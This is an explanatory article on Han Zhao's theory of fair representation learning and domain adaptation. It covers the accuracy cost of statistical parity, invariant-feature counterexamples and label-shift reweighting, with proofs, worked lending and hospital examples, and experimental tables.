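# Han Zhao's theory of fair representation learning and trustworthy machine learning

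## Zhao's research aims, his public statements and the basic concepts

Han Zhao is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. He works on the theory of machine learning, in which programs learn to make predictions from examples. His best-known results concern a popular way of making such programs fair, which is to train a model so that its internal features look the same for different groups of people. Zhao and his coauthors proved that such a model must sometimes make more errors, and they calculated a minimum for these errors. They found a related problem with using the same technique to adapt a model from one source of data to another. Much of his later work is about correcting the outputs of models, including large language models, after training.

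Zhao studied at Tsinghua University and the University of Waterloo, then took his doctorate in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University in 2020, with Geoff Gordon as his adviser. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was at the investment firm D. E. Shaw from March 2020 until he moved to Illinois in August 2021. There he heads the Trustworthy Machine Learning Group. The CV, which dates from about 2024, lists fairness and transfer learning among his research interests, but not language models. His faculty page at the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science, *Han Zhao*, now lists the post-training and alignment of large language models, meaning the further training that makes a language model behave as people want.

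### Four aspects of trustworthy machine learning

Zhao (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, a lecture at a summer school in Okinawa, divided trustworthy machine learning into four aspects. Robustness means that a model keeps working when the data change or someone tampers with them. Fairness concerns how a model treats different groups. Privacy covers both attempts to infer personal attributes from a model or its features and the removal of a person's data from a model already trained on that data. Interpretability means that people can understand why a model gave a particular answer. Zhao drew the four as quadrants around a centre marked "Efficiency & Accuracy". The same chart appears in Adams (2025), *CS professor Han Zhao wins two NSF awards*, a university news report of August 2025.

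Many of Zhao's papers study how much accuracy, the centre of the chart, a model must lose to satisfy one of the outer requirements. The quadrants also overlap. His analysis of features that look alike across groups applies to fairness when the groups are demographic, and to robustness when they are sources of data.

Zhao's public statements on reliability come mostly from lectures, conference talks and award announcements. A web search found no interview with him about catastrophic AI risk or AI governance. In *Fair and Optimal Prediction via Post-Processing*, a one-page statement for a 2024 AI conference, Zhao (2024) wrote that models can perpetuate the discrimination in their training data. He called this a major obstacle to using them in areas such as criminal justice, medical testing and hiring. He proposed starting with theory, because researchers need to know how much accuracy a model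 must lose to be fair before they can design an algorithm that keeps the loss to that minimum.

Two awards from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) show how he wants to extend this work. The CAREER award, a $600,000 grant that runs through July 2030, supports work on post-processing, or changing a trained model's outputs to meet a requirement without retraining the model. For example, Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, correct an existing classifier's predictions using its estimate of each person's group.

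Adams presents the CAREER project as an answer to the weaknesses of language models. The NSF abstract addresses large neural networks in general, which it describes as hard to interpret and prone to fail on data unlike their training data. The project covers group fairness, generalization to new tasks and domains, and data attribution, which aims to explain a prediction by tracing it to the training examples that influenced it. According to the abstract, post-processing suits all three strands because it remains practical for very large models.

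### Black boxes and interpretability by design

The other award, $500,000 through August 2028, funds work on a different kind of model. Zhao told Adams that people call deep neural networks "black boxes" because "it's difficult to understand exactly how they make decisions". The networks learn complicated functions of very many variables, with no structure that a person can read. He thought the problem was more pressing now that companies deploy ever larger models.

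One common remedy is to fit a simpler model to the network afterwards to explain its decisions. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, a paper from Zhao's group, argue that such explanations can mislead. The simpler model may perform about as well as the network while relying on entirely different features, and so attribute a decision to features that played no part in it. They prefer a system in which each part has a purpose that people understand from the start.

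Their system first uses a neural network to estimate the probability of each colour, shape and symbol in a photograph of a traffic sign. A probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that encodes a joint probability distribution, then gives the probability of each type of sign for each combination of those properties. A red circle with a slash, for instance, makes "no entry" likely. To score "no entry", the system multiplies the probability of each combination by the probability that a sign with those properties means "no entry", then adds the results. A person can look up which combination contributed most to the answer and can write known rules into the circuit by hand.

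Chen and colleagues prove that the whole system's error is at most the sum of the network's errors on the individual properties plus twice the circuit's error. They measure all these errors by total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. The proof assumes that the chosen properties contain everything relevant to the answer and that they are independent of one another once the image is known. These assumptions seem reasonable for traffic signs, which people designed to differ in colour and shape, but less so for faces or animals.

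The accuracy figures fit that suspicion. On German traffic signs the best version of the system scored 99.94%, level with an ordinary deep network. On a set of animal photographs it scored 87.3% to the ordinary network's 93.4%, and on a difficult task with celebrity faces 33.7% to 37.0%. Chen and colleagues describe the remaining gaps as small, but on the animals their system makes nearly twice as many errors as the ordinary network. Part of the system is also still opaque. Chen and Zhao (2025) concede in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* that the network that recognises the properties "remains a black box", and that an attacker can fool it with tiny changes to an image. They show that adding the circuit makes the system no easier to attack, so its robustness depends only on that network.

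### Three meanings of fairness in a lending example

Most of Zhao's theory concerns fairness between groups. Take a bank that decides on loans as an example. The bank has an applicant's record X, which might include income and repayment history. The true label Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. The classifier's prediction Ŷ is 1 if the bank approves the loan. The sensitive attribute A records a protected characteristic, such as sex or race.

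Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in group 0 and 30 in group 1 would repay it. These shares, 60% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. They describe the labels in the data, and a difference between them may reflect past discrimination or poor measurement.

Three criteria for a fair classifier recur in Zhao's work:

- Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires the same approval rate in both groups.
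- Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate (the share of repayers who get a loan) and the same false positive rate (the share of defaulters who get one).
- Accuracy parity requires the same error rate, counting wrongly refused and wrongly approved applicants alike.

Slides from a 2019 machine learning course at the University of Toronto express the criteria as statistical independence conditions. Under statistical parity, Ŷ is independent of A. Under equalized odds, Ŷ is independent of A among people with the same Y. Under accuracy parity, whether the prediction is correct is independent of A. According to the slides, many fairness definitions are incompatible, and the bank example shows how easily a decision rule can satisfy one definition while violating another. The table assumes that the bank can tell exactly who would repay and, when it has a quota to fill, approves repayers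 first.

| The bank's policy | Approved, group 0 / group 1 | Error rate, group 0 / group 1 | Statistical parity | Equalized odds | Accuracy parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only those who would repay | 60 / 30 | 0% / 0% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approve 45 in each group | 45 / 45 | 15% / 15% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approve 60 in each group | 60 / 60 | 0% / 30% | Yes | No | No |
| Approve everyone | 100 / 100 | 40% / 70% | Yes | Yes | No |

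A bank that never makes a mistake violates statistical parity here, because its approval rates equal the two groups' base rates, which differ. If it approves 45 people in each group, it has to refuse 15 repayers in group 0 and lend to 15 defaulters in group 1. Approving everyone satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds but is useless to the bank.

Zhao opens his fairness lecture with a real dispute of this kind. COMPAS, a tool used in a Florida county, scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend within two years. Its scores were well calibrated, meaning that the share of defendants with a given score who reoffended matched that score. Journalists at ProPublica nevertheless found that the error rates compared in equalized odds differed by race, with Black defendants more likely to be wrongly labeled high risk and white defendants more likely to be wrongly labeled low risk.

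### Representations and adversarial training

Deleting the sensitive attribute from the record usually doesn't solve the problem, as Zhao explains, because other entries encode the same information. For example, a postcode can reveal race, and a surname can reveal ethnicity. A more ambitious approach uses an encoder g, typically a neural network, to turn the whole record X into a list of numerical features Z = g(X), called the representation. The classifier receives only Z as input. If Z has the same distribution in both groups, researchers call it a fair representation, or more generally an invariant one.

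The idea is appealing because it provides a guarantee for every classifier later built on Z. Any such classifier approves the applicants whose features fall in some region, so the gap between the groups' approval rates is the difference between their probabilities of falling in that region. Total variation distance is by definition the largest such difference over all regions. Suppose an encoder reduces each record to "high" or "low", and 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 come out high. The total variation distance is 0.4, so no lending rule that uses only this feature can have an approval gap above 40 percentage points. If half of each group came out high, the gap would be zero under every such rule.

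An encoder cannot easily compute this distance when the features are many and continuous. Zhao gets around the difficulty with a guessing game. Someone picks one of the two groups by a fair coin toss, draws a person from it and shows a player only that person's features. The player's best strategy is to name the group in which those features are more common, and the chance of error is then

error = ½ − ½ × (total variation distance).

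With the high-or-low encoder, the player guesses group 0 when the output is "high" and group 1 when it is "low", and is wrong 30% of the time. When the two groups' distributions are identical, the player can do no better than flipping a coin. Making the groups indistinguishable to the best possible guesser is therefore the same as reducing the distance between their distributions to zero.

Adversarial training puts a second neural network, the discriminator, in the player's seat. Training repeats the following steps on small batches of data:

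1. The encoder turns each applicant's record into features.
2. The classifier predicts from the features whether the applicant would repay, and a loss function measures its mistakes.
3. The discriminator guesses the applicant's group from the same features, with a loss function of its own.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the classifier and the discriminator so that each gets better at its task.
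5. It adjusts the encoder to help the classifier and to make the discriminator worse.

In symbols, the encoder and classifier minimise L_y − λL_d while the discriminator maximises it, where L_y is the prediction loss, L_d is the discriminator's loss, and λ sets how much fairness counts. Because of the minus sign, lowering the discriminator's loss raises the encoder's total. With λ = 0, the discriminator has no effect on the encoder. Programmers often insert a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. It passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient that comes back, so the encoder learns to raise the loss that the discriminator learns to lower.

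The formula above holds for the best possible discriminator, but a real one may fail to guess the group because it is too small or badly trained. In that case, the features can still reveal the group to a stronger network, and a later classifier can still treat the groups differently.

Researchers still had reasons for optimism. Deep networks learn rich features, and *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) describes the hope of reducing bias while keeping the data useful. A flexible encoder might drop whatever identifies the group and keep whatever predicts repayment. The method also suits an organisation that shares data with recipients it does not trust, because the organisation can release Z instead of X and need not inspect what they build. The designer can also use λ to choose how much usefulness to trade for fairness.

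Zhao lists about as many drawbacks of fair representation learning as benefits. The optimisation problem is hard to solve, especially with nonlinear encoders, and the fairness guarantee can fail if the population of applicants changes. He also noted that the method "(Inevitably?)" hurts accuracy. Zhao and Gordon had already shown that some loss of accuracy is inevitable when groups have different base rates, by proving a lower bound on the combined error of any method that learns fair representations.

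## Why equal prediction rates cost accuracy when base rates differ

The lower bound of Zhao and Gordon covers every classifier that satisfies statistical parity, including one that uses no learned representation. Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates of two groups, and Err₀ and Err₁ the classifier's error rates on them. If the classifier makes positive predictions at the same rate in both groups, then

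Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

The left-hand side is the joint error, which counts both groups equally whatever their sizes. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of |p₀ − p₁|/2 or more. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), Zhao and his coauthors warn that this could be large in settings such as criminal justice.

A NeurIPS referee for Zhao and Gordon's paper asked whether collecting more data would get around the result. It would not, because the theorem concerns the whole population, not a sample from it. Zhao and Gordon suggested weighting the training examples so that the groups' base rates match. That makes the bound zero on the weighted data, but a bank, for example, lends to the original population, where the base rates still differ.

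### The proof and its extension to representations

The proof needs only the triangle inequality and the total variation distance, which in symbols is

d_TV(P, Q) = the maximum of |P(E) − Q(E)| over all events E.

A yes-or-no variable has only two events of interest, "yes" and "no", and both give the same difference. The distance between the two groups' labels is therefore |p₀ − p₁|. If r₀ and r₁ are the shares of each group that receive a positive prediction, the distance between the groups' predictions is |r₀ − r₁|. The argument then runs as follows:

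1. Within a group, the approval rate can differ from the base rate only through mistakes. Each wrongly refused applicant pulls it down and each wrongly approved one pushes it up, so the two kinds of mistake partly cancel. Hence |p₀ − r₀| ≤ Err₀ and |p₁ − r₁| ≤ Err₁.
2. By the triangle inequality, a direct route is never longer than a detour. Going from p₀ to p₁ by way of r₀ and r₁ gives |p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − r₀| + |r₀ − r₁| + |r₁ − p₁|.
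3. Putting the error rates from step 1 into step 2 gives |p₀ − p₁| ≤ Err₀ + |r₀ − r₁| + Err₁.

Under statistical parity the middle term is zero, which proves the theorem. If the classifier satisfies parity only approximately, the same line gives

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − |r₀ − r₁|.

Each percentage point of difference that a regulator allows between the approval rates lowers the minimum by one point. A perfect classifier's approval rates differ by the same amount as the base rates, so its minimum is zero.

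The step to representations uses the data processing inequality, which states that applying the same function to two distributions cannot move them further apart. For a classifier that sees only the features Z, the gap in approval rates is therefore at most the total variation distance between the groups' features. This gives

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − d_TV(Z₀, Z₁),

where Z₀ and Z₁ are the features of the two groups. Take base rates of 0.6 and 0.2. With the earlier high-or-low encoder, whose distance is 0.4, the bound vanishes. If an encoder instead marks 55% of one group and 45% of the other as "high", every classifier that anyone later builds on it has a joint error of at least 0.3.

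Zhao and Gordon also proved similar bounds using the Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon distances. When the representation is exactly invariant, the total variation bound is the strongest of the three. The Jensen–Shannon distance is more closely linked to adversarial training, because it determines the lowest loss a discriminator can reach when the two groups are weighted equally.

### A bank with perfect information

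Suppose the bank knows exactly who would repay, and 60% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 would. It approves the same share r of each group, taking repayers first. For any r between 0.2 and 0.6, the bank wrongly refuses a share 0.6 − r of group 0 and wrongly approves a share r − 0.2 of group 1. The joint error, which is the sum of these two shares, is 0.4 for every r in this range and higher outside it.

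| Approval rate in both groups | Error, group 0 | Error, group 1 | Joint error | Overall error, groups of equal size | Overall error, group 0 is 90% of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.6 | 30% | 46% |
| 20% | 40% | 0% | 0.4 | 20% | 36% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 0.4 | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.4 | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 10% | 50% | 0.6 | 30% | 14% |

When group 0 makes up 90% of applicants, a bank minimizing overall error will approve 60% of each group. Its overall error is then only 4%, but all the errors fall on the minority, where 40% of decisions are wrong. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, warned that a minority can lose accuracy this way while overall accuracy hardly seems to change. He also extended the theorem to numerical predictions, such as income, showing that under statistical parity the two groups' mean absolute errors add up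 to at least the difference between their true averages.

The errors in the minority group are all loans to people who will default. The theorem gives such a loan the same weight as a wrongful refusal, though the two have very different consequences for the applicant.

To reach a joint error of 0.4, the bank also needs information about group membership, because it refuses repayers in one group and approves defaulters in the other. Suppose its features show only who would repay. Any rule that favours repayers then approves a larger share of group 0, so the bank can reach parity only by ignoring the features. Its best option is to refuse everyone, which gives a joint error of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, twice the bound.

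In the 2022 journal version, Zhao and Gordon added an algorithm to show that the bound is tight, meaning that no higher bound could hold in general. The algorithm starts from the most accurate classifier for each group, which may be unfair together, and returns a randomized classifier, one that decides some cases by chance. The bank could similarly refuse each repayer in group 0 with probability one third and approve each defaulter in group 1 with probability one quarter. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 40% and an error rate of 20%. With perfect information, the error rate doesn't depend on which repayers the bank refuses. With noisy data, it is better to change the decisions in doubtful cases, and Zhao later worked out the exact minimum error for that setting.

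Enforcing parity through a representation need not reduce accuracy further. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) constructed fair representations that lose no accuracy compared with the best classifier satisfying parity.

The journal version also covers more than two groups. Zhao and Gordon found no general formula for the minimum, but they showed that it can be computed efficiently by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The task, which they call the TV-Barycenter problem, is to find the single distribution of predictions with the smallest total distance to the label distributions of all the groups. Some cases are easy to solve by hand. For example, with perfect information and base rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the best common approval rate is the middle one, 0.3, and the three error rates add up to 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.4.

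### The Adult census experiment

Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict from 114 attributes whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The base rates are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, a difference of 0.197, and men make up 67.3% of the data. After preparation, the training set had 30,162 people and the test set had 15,060.

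They first trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers. Then they attached a discriminator to the last hidden layer and trained again with four weights on the discriminator's loss, keeping the learning rate, batch size and other settings the same. The table gives their results, and its last column shows the bound for approximate parity (0.197 minus the prediction-rate gap).

| Weight on the discriminator's loss | Overall error | Joint error | Prediction-rate gap | Accuracy gap | Lower bound on joint error |
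|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.115 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.116 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.106 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.106 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.112 | 0.169 |

As the weight increased, the joint error rose from 0.275 to 0.360 and the gap in prediction rates fell from 0.189 to 0.028. Zhao and Gordon took this as confirmation of their theory, and the changes did go in the direction they expected. The sizes of the changes are less informative, because even exact parity only guarantees a joint error of at least 0.197, and the ordinary network already exceeded that with no fairness constraint. Census records do not determine income, so any classifier makes many mistakes on these data. The bound therefore does not measure how much error fairness adds on noisy data.

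Adding the discriminator with a weight of 5 removed about five sixths of the prediction-rate gap and raised the overall error by less than one percentage point. Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by only another 0.004 and raised the joint error by 0.065. The theorem explains almost none of that increase in joint error, which probably occurred because such a heavy weight made the encoder discard information about income that it could have kept.

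The error rates for each gender, calculated from the joint error and the accuracy gap, support this reading. Between training without a discriminator and training at the highest weight, the error rose from 19.5% to 23.6% for men and from 8.0% to 12.4% for women. Predicting a low income for every woman would be wrong about 11.3% of the time, so at the highest weight the network did worse on women than that.

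*Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) gives a way to calculate the best trade-off between fairness and performance that any representation could achieve. The method reduces the search for optimal fair representations to a compact discrete problem that standard software can solve. Developers can compare a trained encoder with the resulting curve to see how much of its performance loss is unavoidable and how much better training could avoid.

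### When invariant features bring accuracy parity

Zhao and Gordon paired the lower bound with a more positive result. For any classifier on features Z,

|Err₀ − Err₁| ≤ n₀ + n₁ + d_TV(Z₀, Z₁) + D.

Here n₀ and n₁ are the noise in each group, meaning the error rate of the best possible rule for that group. D is how often the two groups' best rules disagree, measured in whichever group gives the smaller figure. If there is little noise and the best rules rarely disagree, making the features invariant forces the two groups' error rates to be close.

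The proof compares the classifier with the best rule for each group. The classifier's error rate in a group differs from its rate of disagreement with that group's best rule by at most the noise. Replacing one group's best rule with the other's changes the rate of disagreement by at most D. Once both groups use the same rule, whether the classifier disagrees with it depends only on the features, so the rate of disagreement differs between the groups by at most the total variation distance between their feature distributions.

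In the experiment, the accuracy gap hardly changed. It was 0.115 without a discriminator and 0.112 at the highest weight, with a low of 0.106 in between. Zhao and Gordon described the gap as gradually decreasing and attributed the slow pace to noise and to differences between the groups' best rules. A referee of their paper was less sure after seeing an extra row of results, noting that it continued the pattern for error but not for accuracy parity, "which seems unusual".

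The result is less unusual given how large the upper bound on the accuracy gap must be. The bound holds for every classifier, including one that predicts "no" for everybody. That classifier's error rates are the base rates, so its accuracy gap is |p₀ − p₁|, and the bound can never be lower than this. For the Adult data, the bound is at least 0.197. The ordinary network's gap was already well below that, at 0.115, so the theorem was no reason to expect the gap to shrink.

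By the same reasoning, if the features are invariant, the noise is negligible and the groups' best rules agree, then the base rates must be equal too. Invariant features can therefore guarantee accuracy parity only when the base rates are close, and in that case statistical parity reduces accuracy only slightly anyway. Another passage in the reviews contains a related question about when the best decisions would be insensitive to group membership, and how that differs from the groups having identical distributions to begin with.

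### Objections to the trade-off

One early criticism was that the theorem is too simple. A NeurIPS referee called the findings "too much obvious" and wanted a new algorithm based on the bounds, but later raised the paper's score from 4 to 6. Another referee disputed that this was the first quantitative account of the trade-off, citing earlier work by Menon and Williamson. Zhao acknowledged that work in his regression paper, describing it as a study of the same trade-off in classification where some errors are weighted more heavily than others. The bound is useful despite its short proof, because it requires only the base rates and also applies to methods not yet invented.

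A more serious objection is that the theorem measures error against the recorded label, which may itself be biased. Suppose a company trains a hiring model on managers' ratings. In each of two groups, 60 out of 100 people do the job well, but prejudiced managers give a good rating to only 20 of the 60 in group 1. A model that picks exactly the good workers satisfies parity and makes no real mistakes. Measured against the ratings, however, its error rate in group 1 is 40%, so parity appears to reduce accuracy only because the managers were prejudiced.

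The theorem holds for any label one chooses, so this example does not refute it. With the true labels, the base rates are equal and the bound is zero. The example shows that a loss of measured accuracy may not be a real loss. But parity alone does not correct the labels. A second model could pick the 20 well-rated people in group 1 and the 40 who do the job badly. It would satisfy parity and have the same 40% error against the ratings, but it would be wrong about 80 of the 100 people. Nobody could tell the two models apart from the ratings alone, so someone who suspects bias in the labels needs outside evidence about who does the job well. If past discrimination has changed the outcomes themselves, for instance by leaving one group with less training, the true base rates may differ, and then the trade-off remains.

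Whether fairness must reduce accuracy also depends on the fairness criterion. In lecture slides, Nisarg Shah of the University of Toronto gives the lower bound for statistical parity and notes that equalized odds has no such bound, because a perfectly accurate classifier already satisfies it. A study that equalizes true positive rates and finds almost no loss of accuracy is therefore compatible with Zhao and Gordon's theorem. Equalized odds can still reduce accuracy when the data are noisy, but the difference in base rates does not set a minimum loss.

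Recent work calculates the loss of accuracy separately for each fairness criterion. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the form of the most accurate classifier under a limit on a chosen disparity. The limit can apply to gaps between groups in positive prediction rates, true positive rates or false positive rates. The derivation builds on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test for a given rate of false alarms.

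Finally, statistical parity may be the wrong goal. Shah's slides describe an extreme case where everyone in one group has a positive label and everyone in the other has a negative one, so a classifier can achieve parity only by deliberately giving wrong answers. Shah also asks what should happen when groups are not equally entitled to the outcome. If one group has a disease more often, equal rates of positive test results would be a strange aim, since the errors would mean missed diagnoses or needless treatment. The case for parity is stronger in hiring or lending, where today's decisions affect future base rates. An employer might accept some errors against current labels so that more people from a disadvantaged group gain experience. Zhao and Gordon's theorem cannot show whether that would work, because it takes the base rates as fixed.

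## Why matching features across domains can fail

Domain adaptation means training a model on labelled data from one domain, the source, so that it works on another, the target, which has few or no labels. For example, a model may be trained on X-rays labelled by doctors at one hospital, and a second hospital may want to use it on images from a different machine. The model may fail there if it has learned to rely on the brightness of the first machine's images.

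A popular remedy is the adversarial training described earlier, with a discriminator that guesses which hospital an image came from. The best-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). Its classifier learns only from source labels. The hope is that low error on the source will carry over to the target because the features look the same in both domains.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) showed that an encoder can match features across domains and have low source error, yet still fail on the target domain. Matching alone is not enough, since an encoder that turns every image into the same number matches the domains perfectly and is useless. Requiring low source error would usually rule out that encoder, but it does not rule out every such failure.

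### A counterexample with perfectly matched features

In one example, each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. The rule "predict 1 between −½ and 3/2" labels every input correctly in both domains.

Now let the encoder add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can separate them. The labels, however, are now reversed:

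| Feature | True label in the source | True label in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Between ½ and 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any prediction a classifier makes for a given feature is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Every classifier therefore has a joint error of exactly 1, so one that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target example.

A different encoder would have worked. It adds 1 to each source input as before but replaces each target input x with 2 − x. The features again match perfectly, and this time the labels agree too. Both encoders allow zero source error and leave zero distance between the domains, so they score equally on the training objective, and identifying the better one would require target labels.

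Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath independently reached the same conclusion in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019). In their example, the inputs are points in a square centred on zero, and the label is 1 when the vertical coordinate is positive. Source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points fill the other two. The encoder keeps only one coordinate. Either coordinate has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly, because the two coordinates always have opposite signs in the source. In the target they have the same sign, so a classifier trained on the horizontal coordinate gets every target point wrong.

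### An upper bound on target error

Zhao and his coauthors then proved what would be sufficient for adaptation to succeed. For any classifier on the features,

Err_T ≤ Err_S + d(Z_S, Z_T) + D.

Err_S and Err_T are the error rates on the source and the target. The distance d is the largest difference between a region's probability in the source and its probability in the target, among all regions on which two of the available classifiers could disagree. It never exceeds the total variation distance, and researchers can estimate it from unlabelled data. D is how often the correct labelling rules of the two domains disagree, measured in whichever domain has the lower rate. The bound is closely related to the accuracy parity theorem in the previous section.

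In the counterexample the three terms are 0, 0 and 1, and the target error is 1. Adversarial training reduces the first two terms but does not account for the third, D. The theorem therefore shows that the method relies on D being small, which nobody can check without target labels.

An older bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues inspired much of the work on invariant features. Its last term is the smallest joint error that any available classifier can achieve. That term is harmless if it is small and fixed, but it depends on the encoder, and in the counterexample it rises from 0 to 1. Johansson and colleagues proved that encoding the inputs can never lower it.

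Many researchers assume covariate shift, in which the inputs differ between domains but the relation between input and label stays the same. D is then zero on the raw inputs, but an encoder can still break the relation by merging inputs with different labels. In the counterexample, −0.75 and 1.25 both become 0.25, though the first has label 0 and the second has label 1. The encoder has created conditional shift, a difference between domains in how features and labels are related.

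### A lower bound when label shares differ

The same 2019 paper gives a condition that is necessary for success. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions P and Q through their average M = (P + Q)/2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from M is the sum of P log₂(P/M) over all outcomes. Averaging this quantity for P and for Q gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and its square root is the distance d_JS, which lies between 0 and 1. If the labels of the two domains are at least as far apart as the features, then

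Err_S + Err_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))².

Suppose 50% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia, compared with 90% at a second, specialist clinic. The average of the two distributions is 70% ill and 30% healthy. The hospitals' divergences from this average are 0.126 and 0.168, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is their mean, 0.147, and the distance is its square root, 0.383. If the features are perfectly matched, the joint error must be at least ½ × 0.147, or about 0.07.

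The total variation form of the bound, also used in the fairness theorem, gives 0.4 for the same case, which is the difference between the two hospitals' shares. The Jensen–Shannon version is weaker because its proof, which also uses the triangle inequality, must use the square roots of the error rates. For matched features, the Jensen–Shannon bound is at most half the total variation bound.

Using separate encoders for the two domains does not help, since the lower bound still applies. As Zhao and his coauthors acknowledge, the bound does not explain the counterexample. Half the labels in each domain of the counterexample are positive, so the bound is zero even though the true joint error is 1. The bound describes failures caused by label shift, a difference in how common each label is, while the counterexample fails because of conditional shift.

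### Target accuracy during training

To test the theory, the team trained DANN to recognise digits across MNIST and USPS, which contain handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They reduced every image to 16 × 16 greyscale pixels and used the same small network throughout. The proportions of the ten digits differ between the collections.

In all four adaptation tasks the team plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The team concluded that training the encoder and discriminator for too long can hurt target accuracy when label shares differ between domains. The pattern fits the theory but does not establish the cause. A network could also lose target accuracy because it overfits the source, or because the encoder matches the wrong digits for reasons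 unrelated to label shares.

Johansson and colleagues varied the label shares directly by keeping all ten MNIST digits in the source and removing more and more digits from the target, which was otherwise identical. Ordinary training on the source should do well here, because the source contains everything in the target, but DANN's target error grew steadily as they removed digits. In a harder version, where the target digits were overlaid on photographs, DANN helped when few digits were missing but did no better than training on the source alone once enough were missing.

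They also froze DANN's encoder and retrained only the final classifier with target labels. The resulting network did almost as well as one trained entirely on target labels. The encoder had kept the information needed to recognise the digits, but had mapped target digits to regions that the source classifier assigned to other digits.

Johansson and colleagues concluded that requiring identical distributions is too strict. It is enough for the source to cover the target, meaning that every kind of target example also occurs reasonably often in the source. Their upper bound penalises only the regions where coverage is poor, but it still includes a term for information lost in encoding, which cannot be measured without target labels.

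### Matching features within each label

The following year, Zhao and several coauthors proposed a fix in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Instead of requiring the overall feature distributions to match, they assumed generalized label shift, meaning that examples with the same label have the same feature distribution in both domains. After encoding, sick patients' X-rays should look alike at the two hospitals, and so should healthy patients' X-rays, but the proportions of sick and healthy patients may differ. This allows for a perfect classifier even when those proportions differ, which matching the overall distributions would rule out.

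If the assumption holds, the target features are a reweighted version of the source features. The weight for each label is its share in the target divided by its share in the source. The target shares are unknown, but the classifier's mistakes on the source reveal them. Take the two hospitals again, and suppose that the classifier is right about 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones. At the second hospital it calls 74% of patients sick and 26% healthy. The weights must then satisfy

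0.4 w_sick + 0.1 w_healthy = 0.74
0.1 w_sick + 0.4 w_healthy = 0.26.

The coefficients form the confusion matrix, which records how often each prediction occurs together with each true label in the source. The solution is w_sick = 1.8 and w_healthy = 0.2. Multiplying these weights by the source shares of 50% recovers the true target shares, 90% sick and 10% healthy, without using any target labels.

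Solving such equations exactly is unstable when the data are limited, so the algorithm looks for the non-negative weights that fit best. Training goes as follows:

1. Start with all weights equal to 1.
2. Train the encoder, classifier and discriminator for one pass through the data. In the discriminator's loss, multiply each source example by the weight of its label. In the classifier's loss, count every label equally, however common it is.
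3. Record the confusion matrix on the source and the predictions on the target during the pass.
4. Compute new weights, average them with the old ones and return to step 2.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that, under their assumption, the joint error is at most twice the source error rate on the worst-recognised label. They compared their method with DANN on standard image collections and on harder versions that kept only 30% of the source examples for half of the labels. VisDA, in the table, requires a model trained on synthetic images to recognise real ones, and Office-Home contains pictures of household objects in four styles.

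| Task | No adaptation | DANN | DANN with estimated weights | DANN with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Digits, uneven labels | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, uneven labels | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home, uneven labels | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

With uneven labels, DANN loses much of its advantage, and on Office-Home it is barely better than no adaptation. Reweighting restores most of the advantage. In 100 more tasks using digits, with varying label shares, the reweighted method beat DANN every time, by 6.55 percentage points on average, and the gain grew with the distance between the label distributions. These results use the best accuracy reached at any point in training, which a real user could not identify without target labels. They also leave out DANN's later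 decline.

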